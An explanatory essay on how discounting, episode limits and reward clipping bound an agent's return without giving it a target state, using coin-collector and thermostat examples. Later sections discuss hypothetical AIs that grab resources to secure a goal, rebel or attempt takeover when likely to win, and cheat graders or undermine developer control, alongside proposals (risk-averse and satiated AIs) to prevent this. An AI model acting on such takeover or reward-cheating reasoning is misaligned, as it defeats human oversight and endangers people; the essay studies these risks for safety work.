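# What discounting, finite episodes and reward clipping do to the goals of trained agents

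## Rewards, returns and goals with a reference value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board games, robots that walk and, at scale since 2022, the language models behind chat assistants. The standard aim is to maximize total reward. Over an unlimited future that total can be infinite, and infinite totals can't be used to compare ways of acting. Designers therefore keep the total finite by giving later rewards less weight or by stopping each run after a limited time, and many also cap the reward at each step.

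Discounting, finite episodes and reward clipping do not specify an amount of reward that would be enough. A thermostat, by contrast, has a target temperature and acts against departures from it in either direction. Whether training under limits on reward can produce an agent that works like a thermostat depends on several quantities, which are easy to confuse because all of them can be called "bounded".

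### The learning loop

At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions with good results become more probable. By convention, the reward calculation is part of the environment, even when it runs on the same machine as the agent, because the agent cannot rewrite it at will.

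An agent is in a room where one coin lies within reach at every step. It can either collect the coin, which gives a reward of 1, or wait, which gives 0. The best policy is to collect every time. Because the task is so simple, it is easy to see what a change in the training set-up does.

The return is the sum of rewards, either over an episode or over all future time. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end. If the coin collector collects, waits and collects again in a three-step episode, its return is 2; in a 20-step episode its return can reach 20. An episode terminates when the task itself ends, as when a trapdoor opens and no further reward is possible. The training set-up can also truncate an episode by stopping a task that could have continued, for example with a time limit.

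If the episode never ends, the coins add up to infinity. The usual remedy is a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the first coin counts for 1, the second for 0.9 and the third for 0.81. An endless supply of coins has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the first ten coins provide about 6.5 of that. At γ = 0.99 the same supply has a return of 100, and at γ = 0 only the next coin counts.

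Many training methods add a second network, the critic, which predicts the return still to come from a given state. This prediction is called the value estimate. The correct value depends on the policy. With γ = 0.9, it is 10 if the agent always collects and 5 if the agent tosses a fair coin each time to decide whether to collect. Suppose an untrained critic outputs 3 in every state while the agent collects steadily. A common learning rule moves the estimate part of the way toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, which is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. Repeated updates raise the estimate to 10, the only solution of v = 1 + 0.9v.

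Language models fit the same scheme, with different contents. The right-hand column below follows *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field.

| Term | Coin collector | Language model, after Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State | The room as the agent observes it | The prompt plus the text generated so far |
| Action | Collect or wait | The next token (a word or piece of a word) |
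| Reward | 1 per coin, paid at once | Typically 0 until the end, then one score for the whole response |
| Episode | 20 steps, or no end at all | One response, up to an end marker or a maximum length |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | Commonly 1, since responses have finite length |
| Value estimate | A critic's prediction of coins to come | Often none, since methods without a critic dominate |

When the grader in training gives a mathematics answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the return cannot exceed 1, even without discounting.

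### A thermostat beside the coin collector

A thermostat that controls both a heater and an air conditioner and is set to 20°C heats the room at 17°C, cools it at 23°C, and does nothing at 20°C. The 20°C is its setpoint, a reference value toward which it corrects from both sides. The deviation is the distance between the present value and the setpoint, which is 3 degrees in both the cold room and the warm one. Engineers usually keep the sign as well. *Design of a Comfortable Home HVAC Thermostat* subtracts the room temperature from the set temperature, so that a cold room gives a positive number, and uses the size of that number to judge how much longer the furnace should run.

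The idea that machines with a setpoint have goals in a sense that other machines do not goes back at least to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943). Their paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, was an early work in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by an error, the difference between the present state and the goal state, as in a target-seeking torpedo. They called this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error, whereas positive feedback adds to a signal and corrects nothing. They also warned that badly damped feedback overshoots in both directions, in growing swings that miss the goal, so the controlled quantity may never settle at the setpoint.

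The plain coin collector has no setpoint for coins, because it always prefers to have one more. An agent that aims to hold at least ten coins has a satiable goal, because once it holds ten, nothing it does can further that goal. But it has no reason to give up an eleventh coin that someone hands to it, whereas an agent with a setpoint of exactly ten would put the eleventh back. A thermostat wired only to a heater resembles the "at least ten" agent, since it does nothing about a hot room.

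An agent can use negative feedback to control its movements and still seek more and more of what those movements bring in. The coin collector may well guide its gripper by error correction, moving it left if the coin is to the left and right if the coin is to the right. By the 1943 definition that movement is teleological, but the number of coins still has no reference value.

### Four things that can be bounded

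A quantity is bounded if it cannot exceed some fixed finite number, whatever the agent does. The reward at one step, the return, the critic's estimate and the learned goal can each be bounded. The learned goal is whatever the trained agent actually steers toward, and it is bounded if the score by which it ranks outcomes has an upper limit.

A limit on the reward at each step does not by itself limit the return. The coin collector never receives more than 1 at a step, but its return can grow without limit if there is no discounting and the episode never ends. If R is the largest reward possible at a step, the return is at most R/(1 − γ) with a discount factor γ below 1, or T × R in an undiscounted episode of T steps. The return from the start can also be limited when the reward is not. If the payment per coin starts at 1 and grows by 5% a step, then with γ = 0.9 the discounted total from the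 first step is at most 1/(1 − 0.945), about 18.2, even though the payment for a single coin passes 100 within a hundred steps and keeps rising.

The critic's estimate can be higher or lower than the return. A network with an ordinary output layer can estimate 14 for a state from which the return cannot exceed 10, and training may or may not correct this error. If a designer caps the critic's output at 5, the coins still add up to 10, but the critic can give the same estimate to states whose true values are 6 and 9. Many language-model set-ups have no critic, so they have no such estimate to cap.

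The learned goal is the hardest of the four to determine, because it isn't written in the training code. Suppose an agent trains in rooms of exactly 20 coins, in episodes of 20 steps, so that its undiscounted return can't exceed 20. Training could produce an agent that tries to get as many coins as it can, or one that tries to clear the floor. Either agent would pick up 20 coins and earn 20 in every training episode, so the limit on return doesn't favour one goal over the other. In a larger building with more time and a coin press in the basement, the first agent would have a reason to start the press, but the second would not.

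A standard exercise in the field shows the mismatch in reverse. The agent pushes a cart along a track to keep a hinged pole from falling over, and receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. If the agent kept the pole up forever, its return would be infinite. Yet its behaviour looks much like the thermostat's, because it has to push one way when the pole leans left and the other way when it leans right.

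### What a system was optimized for and what it pursues

The gap between the return and the learned goal is a case of a more general distinction, which owes its current form to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They separated what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. Their example is a bottle cap. Somebody searched through possible designs for one that keeps water in a bottle, so the cap has a purpose, but the cap itself searches for nothing. (Rosenblueth and colleagues had made much the same remark about clocks: people design them with a purpose, and the clock's movement has no final condition that it works toward.)

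A neural network may, like the bottle cap, do no search of its own, or it may run one, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the one that scores best. Hubinger and colleagues called the second kind of network a mesa-optimizer and its internal scoring standard the mesa-objective. The base objective is the standard by which training selects the network, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to produce good performance in training, and it alone drives the network's choices after training.

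They illustrated the split with a maze in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical rewards, so more training in those mazes can't distinguish them. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent with the second objective navigates competently to a red object instead of a door.

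This thought experiment shows that the split can occur, but not how often it does. Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers as very poorly understood, and they conceded in a footnote that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent goal. "Learned goal" is therefore the more useful term here. It covers anything that a trained agent reliably steers toward, whether by search or by some cruder mechanism. An agent that only follows fixed habits may have no learned goal in any meaningful sense.

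Limits on reward, such as a discount factor of 0.9 or an episode length of 20 steps, are part of the base objective. They affect which networks score well in training, but the trained network may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

### Rescaling and bending the reward

Multiply every reward by the same positive constant and every return grows or shrinks in that proportion. The order of the returns stays as it was, and so does the best policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved results of this kind for a whole catalogue of changes to the reward. Positive scaling preserves the ranking of trajectories, which are complete courses of events, and also the ranking of lotteries, in which chance decides between trajectories. Apart from scaling, only two kinds of change always preserve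 the ranking of lotteries: altering the reward for events that the agent can never reach, and adding terms that shift every return by the same amount. (Adding a constant to every single reward is another matter when episodes differ in length.)

Bending the scale means changing the rewards so that larger ones stay larger but the proportions between them change. Taking the square root of each reward does this, and each further coin in a handful then adds less than the one before. Suppose the coin collector can choose between one certain coin and a box that has a 30% chance of holding four coins and is otherwise empty. At a reward of 1 per coin, the box is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average and the certain coin is worth 1, so the best policy opens the box. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes the comparison 12 against 10, and the best policy stays the same. With square roots, the box is worth 0.3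 × 2 = 0.6 on average and the certain coin is still worth 1, so the best policy takes the coin.

Taking the square root of each reward can reverse the preference between two routes even when nothing is random. Suppose one route gives one coin at each of three steps, and another gives nothing for two steps and then four coins. Without discounting, the second route has the higher return, 4 against 3. After the square root, its return is 2 and the first route's is still 3. Whether a transformation like this matters depends on which choices the environment offers. In the plain coin room it makes no difference, because collecting coins gives a higher return than waiting with or without it.

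Scaling the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can change other policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that scale matters for policies that choose actions at random, with odds that depend on how much better one action is than another. In the coin room, an agent that waits once collects exactly one coin fewer. If its odds of collecting rather than waiting equal the exponential of the resulting difference in return, it collects 73% of the time when a coin gives a reward of 1 and 95% of the time when it gives 3. The result also covers policies that maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness. Yang and colleagues list entropy regularization, one such bonus, among the exploration methods for language models.

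For an agent that follows the best policy, though, the size of the ceiling on its return means little, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant changes the ceiling but not the best policy. With γ = 0.9, the coin collector's return can never exceed 0.01 if each coin gives a reward of 0.001, or 10,000 if each coin gives a reward of 1,000. In both cases the best policy picks up a coin at every step.

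## Why a limit on total reward is not a target state

A ceiling on the return limits how high an agent can score. Two agents under the same ceiling may still do opposite things when they have more than enough of something, because their behaviour depends on how the score changes as that quantity grows. A goal can be bounded, diminishing or satiable, or have a setpoint, but these properties don't always occur together.

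### Four definitions

Suppose a goal gives every outcome a score u(x), where x is a quantity such as the number of coins the agent holds or the temperature of a room.

- The goal is bounded if there is a fixed number M such that u(x) ≤ M for every x.
- It is diminishing if each further unit adds less than the one before, so that u(x + 1) − u(x) is always smaller than u(x) − u(x − 1).
- It is satiable if the agent can reach a point after which nothing it does can raise the score any further.
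- It has a setpoint x* if u(x) rises all the way up to x* and falls from there on.

A goal whose score is the square root of the number of coins is diminishing but unbounded. The millionth coin adds 0.0005, but a million coins score 1,000 and four million score 2,000. A goal that counts each coin equally up to ten and ignores the rest is bounded and satiable, but it isn't diminishing, since the second coin adds as much as the first. Every satiable goal has a ceiling, which is its score at the point of satiation. But a goal with a ceiling isn't always satiable, because an agent can keep getting closer to the ceiling without ever reaching it.

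A setpoint also fixes a best possible score, but reaching it may satiate the agent only temporarily. A thermostat set to 20°C does nothing while the room is at exactly that temperature, but it has to act again whenever an outside disturbance, such as an open window, changes the temperature.

Part of this vocabulary comes from moral philosophy. In *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, Edward (2022) describes Joseph Raz's distinction between satiable principles, which people can fully satisfy, and insatiable ones, which they can always satisfy further. Raz thought "make people happy" was satiable and "maximize pleasure" insatiable. He later discussed a lifeguard who has reason to save five drowning people, three on one side and two on the other, but cannot save them all. The lifeguard should therefore come as close as possible by saving the three. Edward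 doubts that a morality containing such impossible demands can rest on satiable principles.

The lifeguard's case shows why an artificial agent's point of satiation has to be within reach. An agent that aims for at least ten coins in a building that only ever holds eight will take every coin it can find, exactly as an agent that collects coins without limit would.

### Six objectives compared

The table applies the definitions to six objectives. In two of them, the agent receives a single reward at the end, based on how many coins it holds then. "Remaining value" means the best return the agent can still expect from its current position.

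| Objective | Properties | What the agent does with a surplus | What makes its remaining value fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, at most one per step, discounted with γ = 0.9 | Bounded (at 10) | Keeps it and collects the next coin | A gap in the supply, or an end to it |
| 1 − e^(−coins), scored at the end | Bounded (at 1) and diminishing, never satiated | Keeps it and takes more | Losing coins, or losing the chance of more |
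| min(coins, 10), scored at the end | Bounded (at 10) and satiable, no setpoint | Ignores it, or keeps it as a reserve | Anything that makes it likelier to end with fewer than ten |
| Minus the distance from 20°C at each step, summed without discount | Setpoint; never above 0, but with no floor | Cools the room | Expected departures from 20°C in either direction |
| 1 per step between 19 and 21°C, fading to 0 at 15 and 25°C, discounted with γ = 0.9 | Bounded (between 0 and 10), with a target band | Cools the room until it is back in the band | Expected departures on either side, or an end to the rewards |
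| Distance travelled, without discount | None of the four | Travels on | Less speed or less time, if time is limited |

Discounting weights each coin by its delay, regardless of how many coins the agent already has. The tenth coin counts for less than the first because it arrives later, and two coins at the same step would count for exactly twice as much as one. When the agent reaches the tenth step, that step's coin counts in full and the remaining value is 10 again. If that coin fails to appear, the remaining value drops to 9. Both values would be the same if the agent already had a thousand coins.

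With 1 − e^(−coins), the value of another coin does depend on how many the agent already has. One coin gives a score of 0.63, three give 0.95 and ten give 0.99995. The eleventh adds only about 0.00003, but an agent that has no better option and loses nothing by taking it will still take it.

The agent whose total reward is min(coins, 10) gains nothing from an eleventh coin if the first ten are safe. But if each coin has a 1% chance of vanishing before the count, an agent with ten coins expects to fall short by 0.1 coins. An eleventh coin reduces the expected shortfall to about 0.005, so it adds nearly 0.1 to the expected reward. An agent with a limit on its total reward can therefore still seek more than it needs to reach that limit when it is unsure of keeping what it has.

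Only the two temperature objectives give an agent a reason to get rid of a surplus. One of them has the same discount factor and the same ceiling of 10 as the discounted coin objective, so neither the discount nor the ceiling can explain the difference. The difference comes from the reward at each step, which falls when the room gets too hot as well as too cold. The other temperature objective has no discount and no lower limit on its total. A room that stays 3 degrees off for 100 steps lowers the total by 300, and a longer spell lowers it further.

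When the reward fades to zero with distance from the target, as in some control benchmarks, the agent gets no reward at either 26°C or 30°C. At 30°C, it therefore has a reason to cool the room only if it can foresee, or has learned, that cooling will eventually bring the temperature back into the range that earns reward. The plain distance penalty improves the score with every degree closer to the target, however far off the room is.

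All of this describes agents that pursue the written objective exactly, which trained agents may not do.

### Securing the maximum

According to an old argument in AI safety, an agent with a modest, reachable goal may not stop after achieving it. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, it still gains more from becoming surer that there are ten than from doing nothing. The argument depends on four premises.

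1. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected score, which is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability.
2. The maximum is not certain. The agent may have miscounted, or something may later take away what it has.
3. Some further act, such as a recount, a lock or a guard, would make the maximum more probable.
4. By the agent's own scoring, that act costs less than the extra probability is worth.

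It follows that the agent acts instead of stopping. Since the probability is still below 1 afterwards, the same reasoning can apply again.

Suppose an agent has a 0.999 chance of keeping 100 units of reward and otherwise keeps none. Raising that chance to 0.9999 adds 100 × 0.0009 = 0.09 units to its expected reward. The agent will install a lock that does this if installing it uses up 0.05 units of reward, but not if it uses up 0.2.

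Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, makes the point with a machine that paints cars. Its score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing at least one pink car ranks above a plan with a 0.999 chance. If converting all reachable matter into pink cars makes at least one pink car slightly more likely, that is the best plan under this score.

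Such behaviour can come from doubt about the present, but also from the length of the future. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical superintelligence that cares only about keeping one car red. It could always use more energy to check the car's colour and to build defences that stop anyone from ever painting it blue. An agent with something to protect until the end of time might even prepare for aliens who could arrive in millions of years.

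The best reply is that these precautions can lose the agent more than they gain. Each further step toward certainty adds less than the one before. Raising the probability from 0.9999 to 0.99999 adds 0.009 units, and the next step adds 0.0009. After reaching 0.9999, the agent can gain at most another 0.01 units, so a precaution that loses more than that is not worth taking. If building a wall around the coins has a 1 in 1,000 chance of provoking somebody to take all of them, it loses about 0.1 units in expectation, which is more than the 0.09 it might have gained from a starting point of 0.999. Seizing a power station to run the guards would be much riskier. On these numbers, an agent that is already fairly secure should avoid drastic measures.

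But the reply only works if the agent's own score falls when it uses resources or does harm. The score for pink cars ignores energy, money and damage to other people, so even an improvement in the twentieth decimal place of the probability is worth pursuing. Arbital states a sufficient condition for the extreme result. If for every prospect there is a better one that takes one more erg of energy (a tiny amount), the agent will use up all the energy there is. The only remaining reason to stop is the chance that a precaution backfires and endangers the goal. That reason weakens as the agent becomes more capable, since a stronger agent can take more precautions without provoking anyone who could stop it. The argument about securing the maximum is therefore strong only for an agent with no rivals and nothing else to lose.

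A deadline removes some of the incentive. If the score depends only on how many coins the agent holds at noon, the agent gains nothing by posting guards for the afternoon, but it still has a reason to recount the coins before noon.

Instead of seeking the highest expected score, an agent could be designed as a satisficer, which accepts any plan above some threshold, such as a 0.95 chance of one pink car. This lets the agent paint the car and stop, but, as Arbital points out, doesn't require it to. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance also meets the threshold, however much matter it consumes, and so may a plan in which the satisficer builds a maximizer. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer instead picks at random from, for example, the top 1% of expected outcomes, so it avoids steering toward the most extreme one. Arbital describes this as incremental progress but cautions that it might fall short where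 good long-run outcomes are very improbable.

The argument also applies to a setpoint. Suppose an agent minimizes the total deviation from 20°C over a winter, and a heater failure would add 100 degree-steps (one degree-step is a deviation of one degree for one step). Cutting the chance of failure from 0.001 to 0.0001 is again worth 0.09 degree-steps. An agent that plans ahead would have reason to install a second heater, insulate the walls and protect the power line. It would still cool the room on a hot day, and the coin collectors do nothing comparable, but the setpoint limits only the temperature, not the means the agent can acquire to control it. An ordinary thermostat doesn't acquire such means because it responds only to the present deviation and doesn't compare plans, so the premise about choosing the highest expected score doesn't hold for it.

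### Diminishing value and the price of cooperation

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, describes a practical use for a bounded and diminishing goal. An AI that has acquired goals its developers didn't intend might rebel to pursue them. To address this, Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs so that money, computing power and other resources have diminishing value for them, whatever else they care about. Such an AI would choose $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing.

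They recommend the scoring rule u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α determines how quickly extra dollars lose value. It is the second objective in the table with dollars in place of coins. In their example, α is 0.01 per dollar, so the certain $40 scores 0.330. The gamble scores half of 0.632, or 0.316, so the AI takes the $40.

Suppose the AI believes a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Since no amount of wealth scores more than 1, rebelling scores at most 0.5. People have promised to pay the AI $394 if it cooperates, and it thinks there is a 51% chance they will keep their word. Cooperating then scores 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), which is just above 0.5, so the AI cooperates. An AI that values each unit of resources equally would turn down the same rebellion only if it were offered more than half the universe.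 The $394 is a present value, which Forethought converts to a wage of about 10 cents a day by assuming the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year.

The proposal needs both the ceiling and the diminishing value. If the AI's score were the square root of its wealth, each extra dollar would add less to the score, but the score would have no upper limit. The same promise of $394 would then fail against any rebellion that could win more than about $410, and a larger offer would only raise that threshold. A ceiling without diminishing value also fails if it is too high. An AI that values every dollar equally up to a billion and ignores the rest would refuse to cooperate for less than about $980 million.

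The interest in certainty that can drive an AI to secure its maximum reward can also favour cooperation. The AI reaches 98% of its highest possible score at $394, so its choice depends almost entirely on which course is more likely to deliver a modest amount. That favours cooperation as long as the AI is more likely to be paid than to win a conflict. In an earlier conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman similarly predicted that such an AI would accept credible offers of cooperation unless it thought itself very likely to win a conflict. He also argued that many different goals would produce this kind of caution about resources without special training.

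The exception for likely winners is serious, because no sum of money will keep an AI from rebelling if it is 99.9% sure of winning and 99% sure of payment. Forethought accepts this and hopes instead to pay earlier, weaker AIs to do safety research or reveal their own unintended goals. A curve that is too steep also causes trouble. At α = 0.01 the AI prefers the 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10, but at α = 1 it would steal, because $10 is already almost as good to it as any larger sum. The workable range is wide. With α at one millionth, the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day, which could still be a reasonable price for the work of a very capable AI.

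The curve has a ceiling but no floor, and losses below zero grow very rapidly, so such an AI might want to take over to make catastrophe nearly impossible. Forethought replies that the AI would care almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. In its worked case, an AI likes blue paperclips, dislikes red ones, and faces a 20% chance that 2,000 red ones will appear. A successful rebellion would prevent that, while payment would let the AI offset the damage with 394 blue paperclips. Rebelling leaves a 10% chance of the full catastrophe. Cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of the softened one, which the AI scores as about fifty times less bad, so cooperation is better by a very small margin. The reply depends on payment being available when catastrophe strikes, and Forethought concedes that the AI might refuse instructions that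 multiply a very small risk of catastrophe a thousandfold.

Forethought acknowledges that such an AI always prefers more resources to fewer, and says that not caring about resources at all might be better but may be extremely hard to train. Giving the AI another $1,000 at the outset multiplies every remaining difference in score by the same factor, e^(−10), so an AI very close to its maximum score accepts and declines the same bets as a poor one. Forethought counts this as an advantage, because the AI will not take greater risks as it grows richer, and it will not necessarily work less hard either. People work less when they are rich because they would rather avoid effort, and an AI may have no such preference.

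Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, including Thornley, tested whether training can produce this curve in four language models from the Qwen and Gemma families (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026). They wrote short first-person character descriptions ("I am risk-averse") that included the formula with α = 0.01. They put a description in the prompt of a copy of each model, then trained the original model to answer more like that copy. The training questions were open-ended, and choices between two options with numerical odds appeared only in the test.

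Both Gemma models came close to behaving as if the description were still in their prompt, while the Qwen models moved much less. When the researchers changed the form of the test, such as by hiding the decision in a larger task, the best Qwen versions chose the option that fits the formula in 90% and 95% of cases on average, compared with 46 to 57% for models trained directly on the original test's format. For Gemma, the directly trained models did as well or better. The exact curve was harder to match. An agent with α = 0.01 should choose a coin flip for $100 over a sure $37 but take a sure $39 over the flip, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question near that threshold. All four models also showed an unintended increase in their preference for short-term reward.

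These answers to hypothetical questions about money make it plausible that training can instil a rough tendency to prefer modest, likely gains. Forethought itself says that gambles for $100,000 are hugely different from a real opportunity to take over the world.

### Satisfying what is cheap to satisfy

Alex Mallen's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, March 2026) relies on satiability instead. It starts from the possibility that training leaves an AI with some unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy. The main candidate is a desire for high scores from whatever grades the AI's work. Developers can give a high score using almost no resources, and refusing gives the AI a reason to get one by cheating or undermining their control.

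The comparison is with hunger. Hunger is not a moral motive, but a well-fed person can be perfectly decent, whereas almost anybody will steal if there is no other way to eat. Hungry dogs work harder for treats while the trainer is watching, but they are of little help when they are out of sight or near a spilled bag of food. Redwood Research expects the most important AI work, such as safety research, to resemble the unwatched dog's situation, because people will find it hard to check.

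To find out how much is enough, developers would offer an AI real choices until they found a payment it values as much as a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most. Receiving that payment for certain is worth 99% of that outcome to the AI. The developers would make the payment after every task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, unless they caught the AI undermining their control. If the AI has no other unintended preferences, it would prefer to attempt a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. If it is 95% confident, the threshold is about 94%.

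The bonus is there because a fully satisfied AI may have no reason to try hard. Redwood Research reports that some reviewers expected no loss of usefulness, while others thought failure was almost certain. A satisfied AI that had been working only for reward might give up after its code failed a test several times. Further training could restore its effort, but might also make it want more, so that the original reward no longer satisfied it. If the AI's remaining motives are helpful, the proposal is to drop the bonus and rely on those motives.

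Redwood Research also says that satiation will not work indefinitely, since an AI vastly more powerful than humanity could still take control. For satiation to work even on a weaker AI, the developers must first find out what it wants. The AI must then believe that the developers will provide it, which is difficult when they control nearly everything it sees. In informal trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of this kind, though it chose a donation to charity when pressed. The post supports satiation with arguments and reports no experiment in which it changed an AI's behaviour.

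An AI satisfied in this way is like the agent that wants at least ten coins. It has no setpoint, so it has no reason to lower its score if it gets more than it needed.

### One preference that is never satisfied

AIs trained on many tasks are unlikely to want only one thing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that a mixture of preferences is satiable only if every one of them is. People don't stockpile oxygen once they can breathe, but they also want to make the world better, a wish with no natural end, so their preferences taken together are insatiable. By the same logic, one unsatisfied preference among many would be enough for an AI to want all the resources it can get.

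This is correct as a statement about sums. Suppose an agent's score is min(coins, 10) plus 0.001 for every kilometre it travels. While it has fewer than ten coins, it will rarely travel if doing so delays getting more. Once it has ten, only travel can raise its score, so travel determines everything it does, however small its weight. Redwood Research concedes a similar point about an AI with mixed motivations. If 90% of the AI's motivation can be satisfied with few resources and 10% is ambitious, satisfying the 90% leaves something close to a fully ambitious AI, though one more afraid of getting caught because it now has something to lose.

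The danger of the leftover preference depends on how much reward it can add. In the example, travelling ten million kilometres adds 10,000 points, so the agent would risk its ten coins for it. Suppose instead that the travel term always increases with distance but can't add more than 0.01 points in total. The agent will still travel if doing so doesn't reduce its other reward. But it won't accept more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its coins in order to travel, since that would lower its expected reward by more than travel could ever add. "Insatiable" only means that the agent always prefers a little more, and that preference may be too weak to justify any substantial risk.

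The book and the two proposals differ mainly in how much risk they assume the AI faces. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about superintelligence, which could take what it wants with little danger to itself, so even a faint preference would be enough for it to act. The proposals from Forethought and Redwood Research mainly address AIs that could still lose. The book adds that even a fully satiable AI might need a whole solar system before it was satisfied, and might ruin the Earth on the way without any ill will, much as people destroy chimpanzees' habitat because they want land and wood.

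A satiable preference and a setpoint behave differently when combined with a weak preference for more. If an agent's score is min(coins, 10) plus 0.001 per coin, it will collect coins without end, because each coin after the tenth still raises the score by 0.001 and the satiable preference doesn't penalize the extra coins. If the agent instead has a setpoint of ten coins, with a penalty of 1 for each coin above or below, an eleventh coin gains 0.001 and loses 1, so the agent puts it back. A setpoint can therefore outweigh a weak desire for more, but only for the quantity it regulates. An agent that holds exactly ten coins may still travel forever, and a setpoint for room temperature doesn't limit how many power stations an agent wants.

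## What discounting limits and what it leaves open

Discounting caps the return at a value that depends only on the largest possible reward and γ. This cap doesn't change with the amount of reward the agent has already collected, so an agent can be at the cap at every step and still have a reason to collect the next reward.

### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose that no reward exceeds R in size, where a penalty of 5 counts as size 5. A reward that arrives k steps from now can add at most γᵏR to the return, or take at most that much away. The weights add up to

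S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying the sum S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). The return therefore lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ).

This shortcut works only if the infinite sum converges. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this by cutting the sum off after n rewards. Together, the remaining rewards can change the return by at most γⁿR/(1 − γ), which shrinks toward zero as n grows.

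With a maximum reward of R = 1 per step, the ceiling on the discounted return is 100 at γ = 0.99, about 333 at γ = 0.997 and about 3,333 at γ = 0.9997. The true return stays within these limits, but a critic's estimate of it may not. Changing γ, unlike rescaling the rewards, alters the weight of late rewards relative to early ones, so it can change the best policy as well as the ceiling.

Designers also discount because it helps learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when γ is below 1, the standard update of value estimates is a contraction, meaning that it brings different estimates closer together. When the coin collector's critic raised its estimate from 3 to 3.7 at γ = 0.9, its error fell by 10%, from 7 to 6.3. At γ = 0.9997, a full update removes only 0.03% of the error. At γ = 1, the endless supply of coins has no correct finite value, since no number satisfies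 v = 1 + v.

### The effective horizon

Because distant rewards count for little, a discounted agent behaves almost as if it looked only a certain distance ahead. *AIXIjs* (2017) defines this effective horizon as how far an agent can plan while still covering a chosen share of the available return. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the horizon as ln ε / ln γ steps, rounded up, where ε is the share of the return the agent may ignore. At γ = 0.99, the next 69 steps account for half of the return from a steady supply of coins, and the next 459 account for 99% of it. Researchers also use 1/(1 − γ) steps as a quick measure, which covers about 63% of the return when γ is close to 1.

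| γ | Ceiling if R = 1 | Steps that hold half the return | Steps that hold 99% | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | SAC and TD3 |
| 0.997 | about 333 | 231 | about 1,530 | DreamerV3 |
| 0.9997 | about 3,333 | about 2,310 | about 15,300 | None (for comparison) |
| 0.99984 | 6,300 | about 4,370 | about 29,000 | OpenAI Five |

*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a discount factor of 0.99 to train SAC and TD3, two widely used algorithms for controlling simulated robots. DreamerV3 is an agent that trains inside its own learned model of the environment. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gave it a "discount horizon" of 333 steps, and *Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model* (2026) kept that setting for an agent built on the same code.

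OpenAI Five played the team game Dota 2, in which matches last about 40 minutes on average. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) explains the agent's very high discount factor as a way to favour destroying towers and winning the game over short-term gains such as kills. The agent's 16-step training segments covered 2.1 seconds of play, so each step lasted about 0.13 seconds. With this discount factor, a reward for winning has a weight of about 0.05 at the start of an average match. At γ = 0.99, its weight would be practically zero.

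The horizon summarizes a gradual decline in discount weight, so rewards don't abruptly stop counting at the 69th step. Dropping all rewards beyond the horizon changes the return by at most the chosen share of its maximum. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) relies on this bound for a general class of discounting schemes. The bound holds only when rewards are bounded. If the reward per coin keeps growing, most of the return can come from far beyond the horizon.

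### Why the collector never has enough

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that the horizon also has a constant length under ordinary discounting, so it moves forward with the agent. The collector's remaining value therefore doesn't depend on how many coins it already holds. At γ = 0.99, that value is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 if the agent collects a coin now and 0.99 × 100 = 99 if it waits one step, so collecting now always adds exactly 1.

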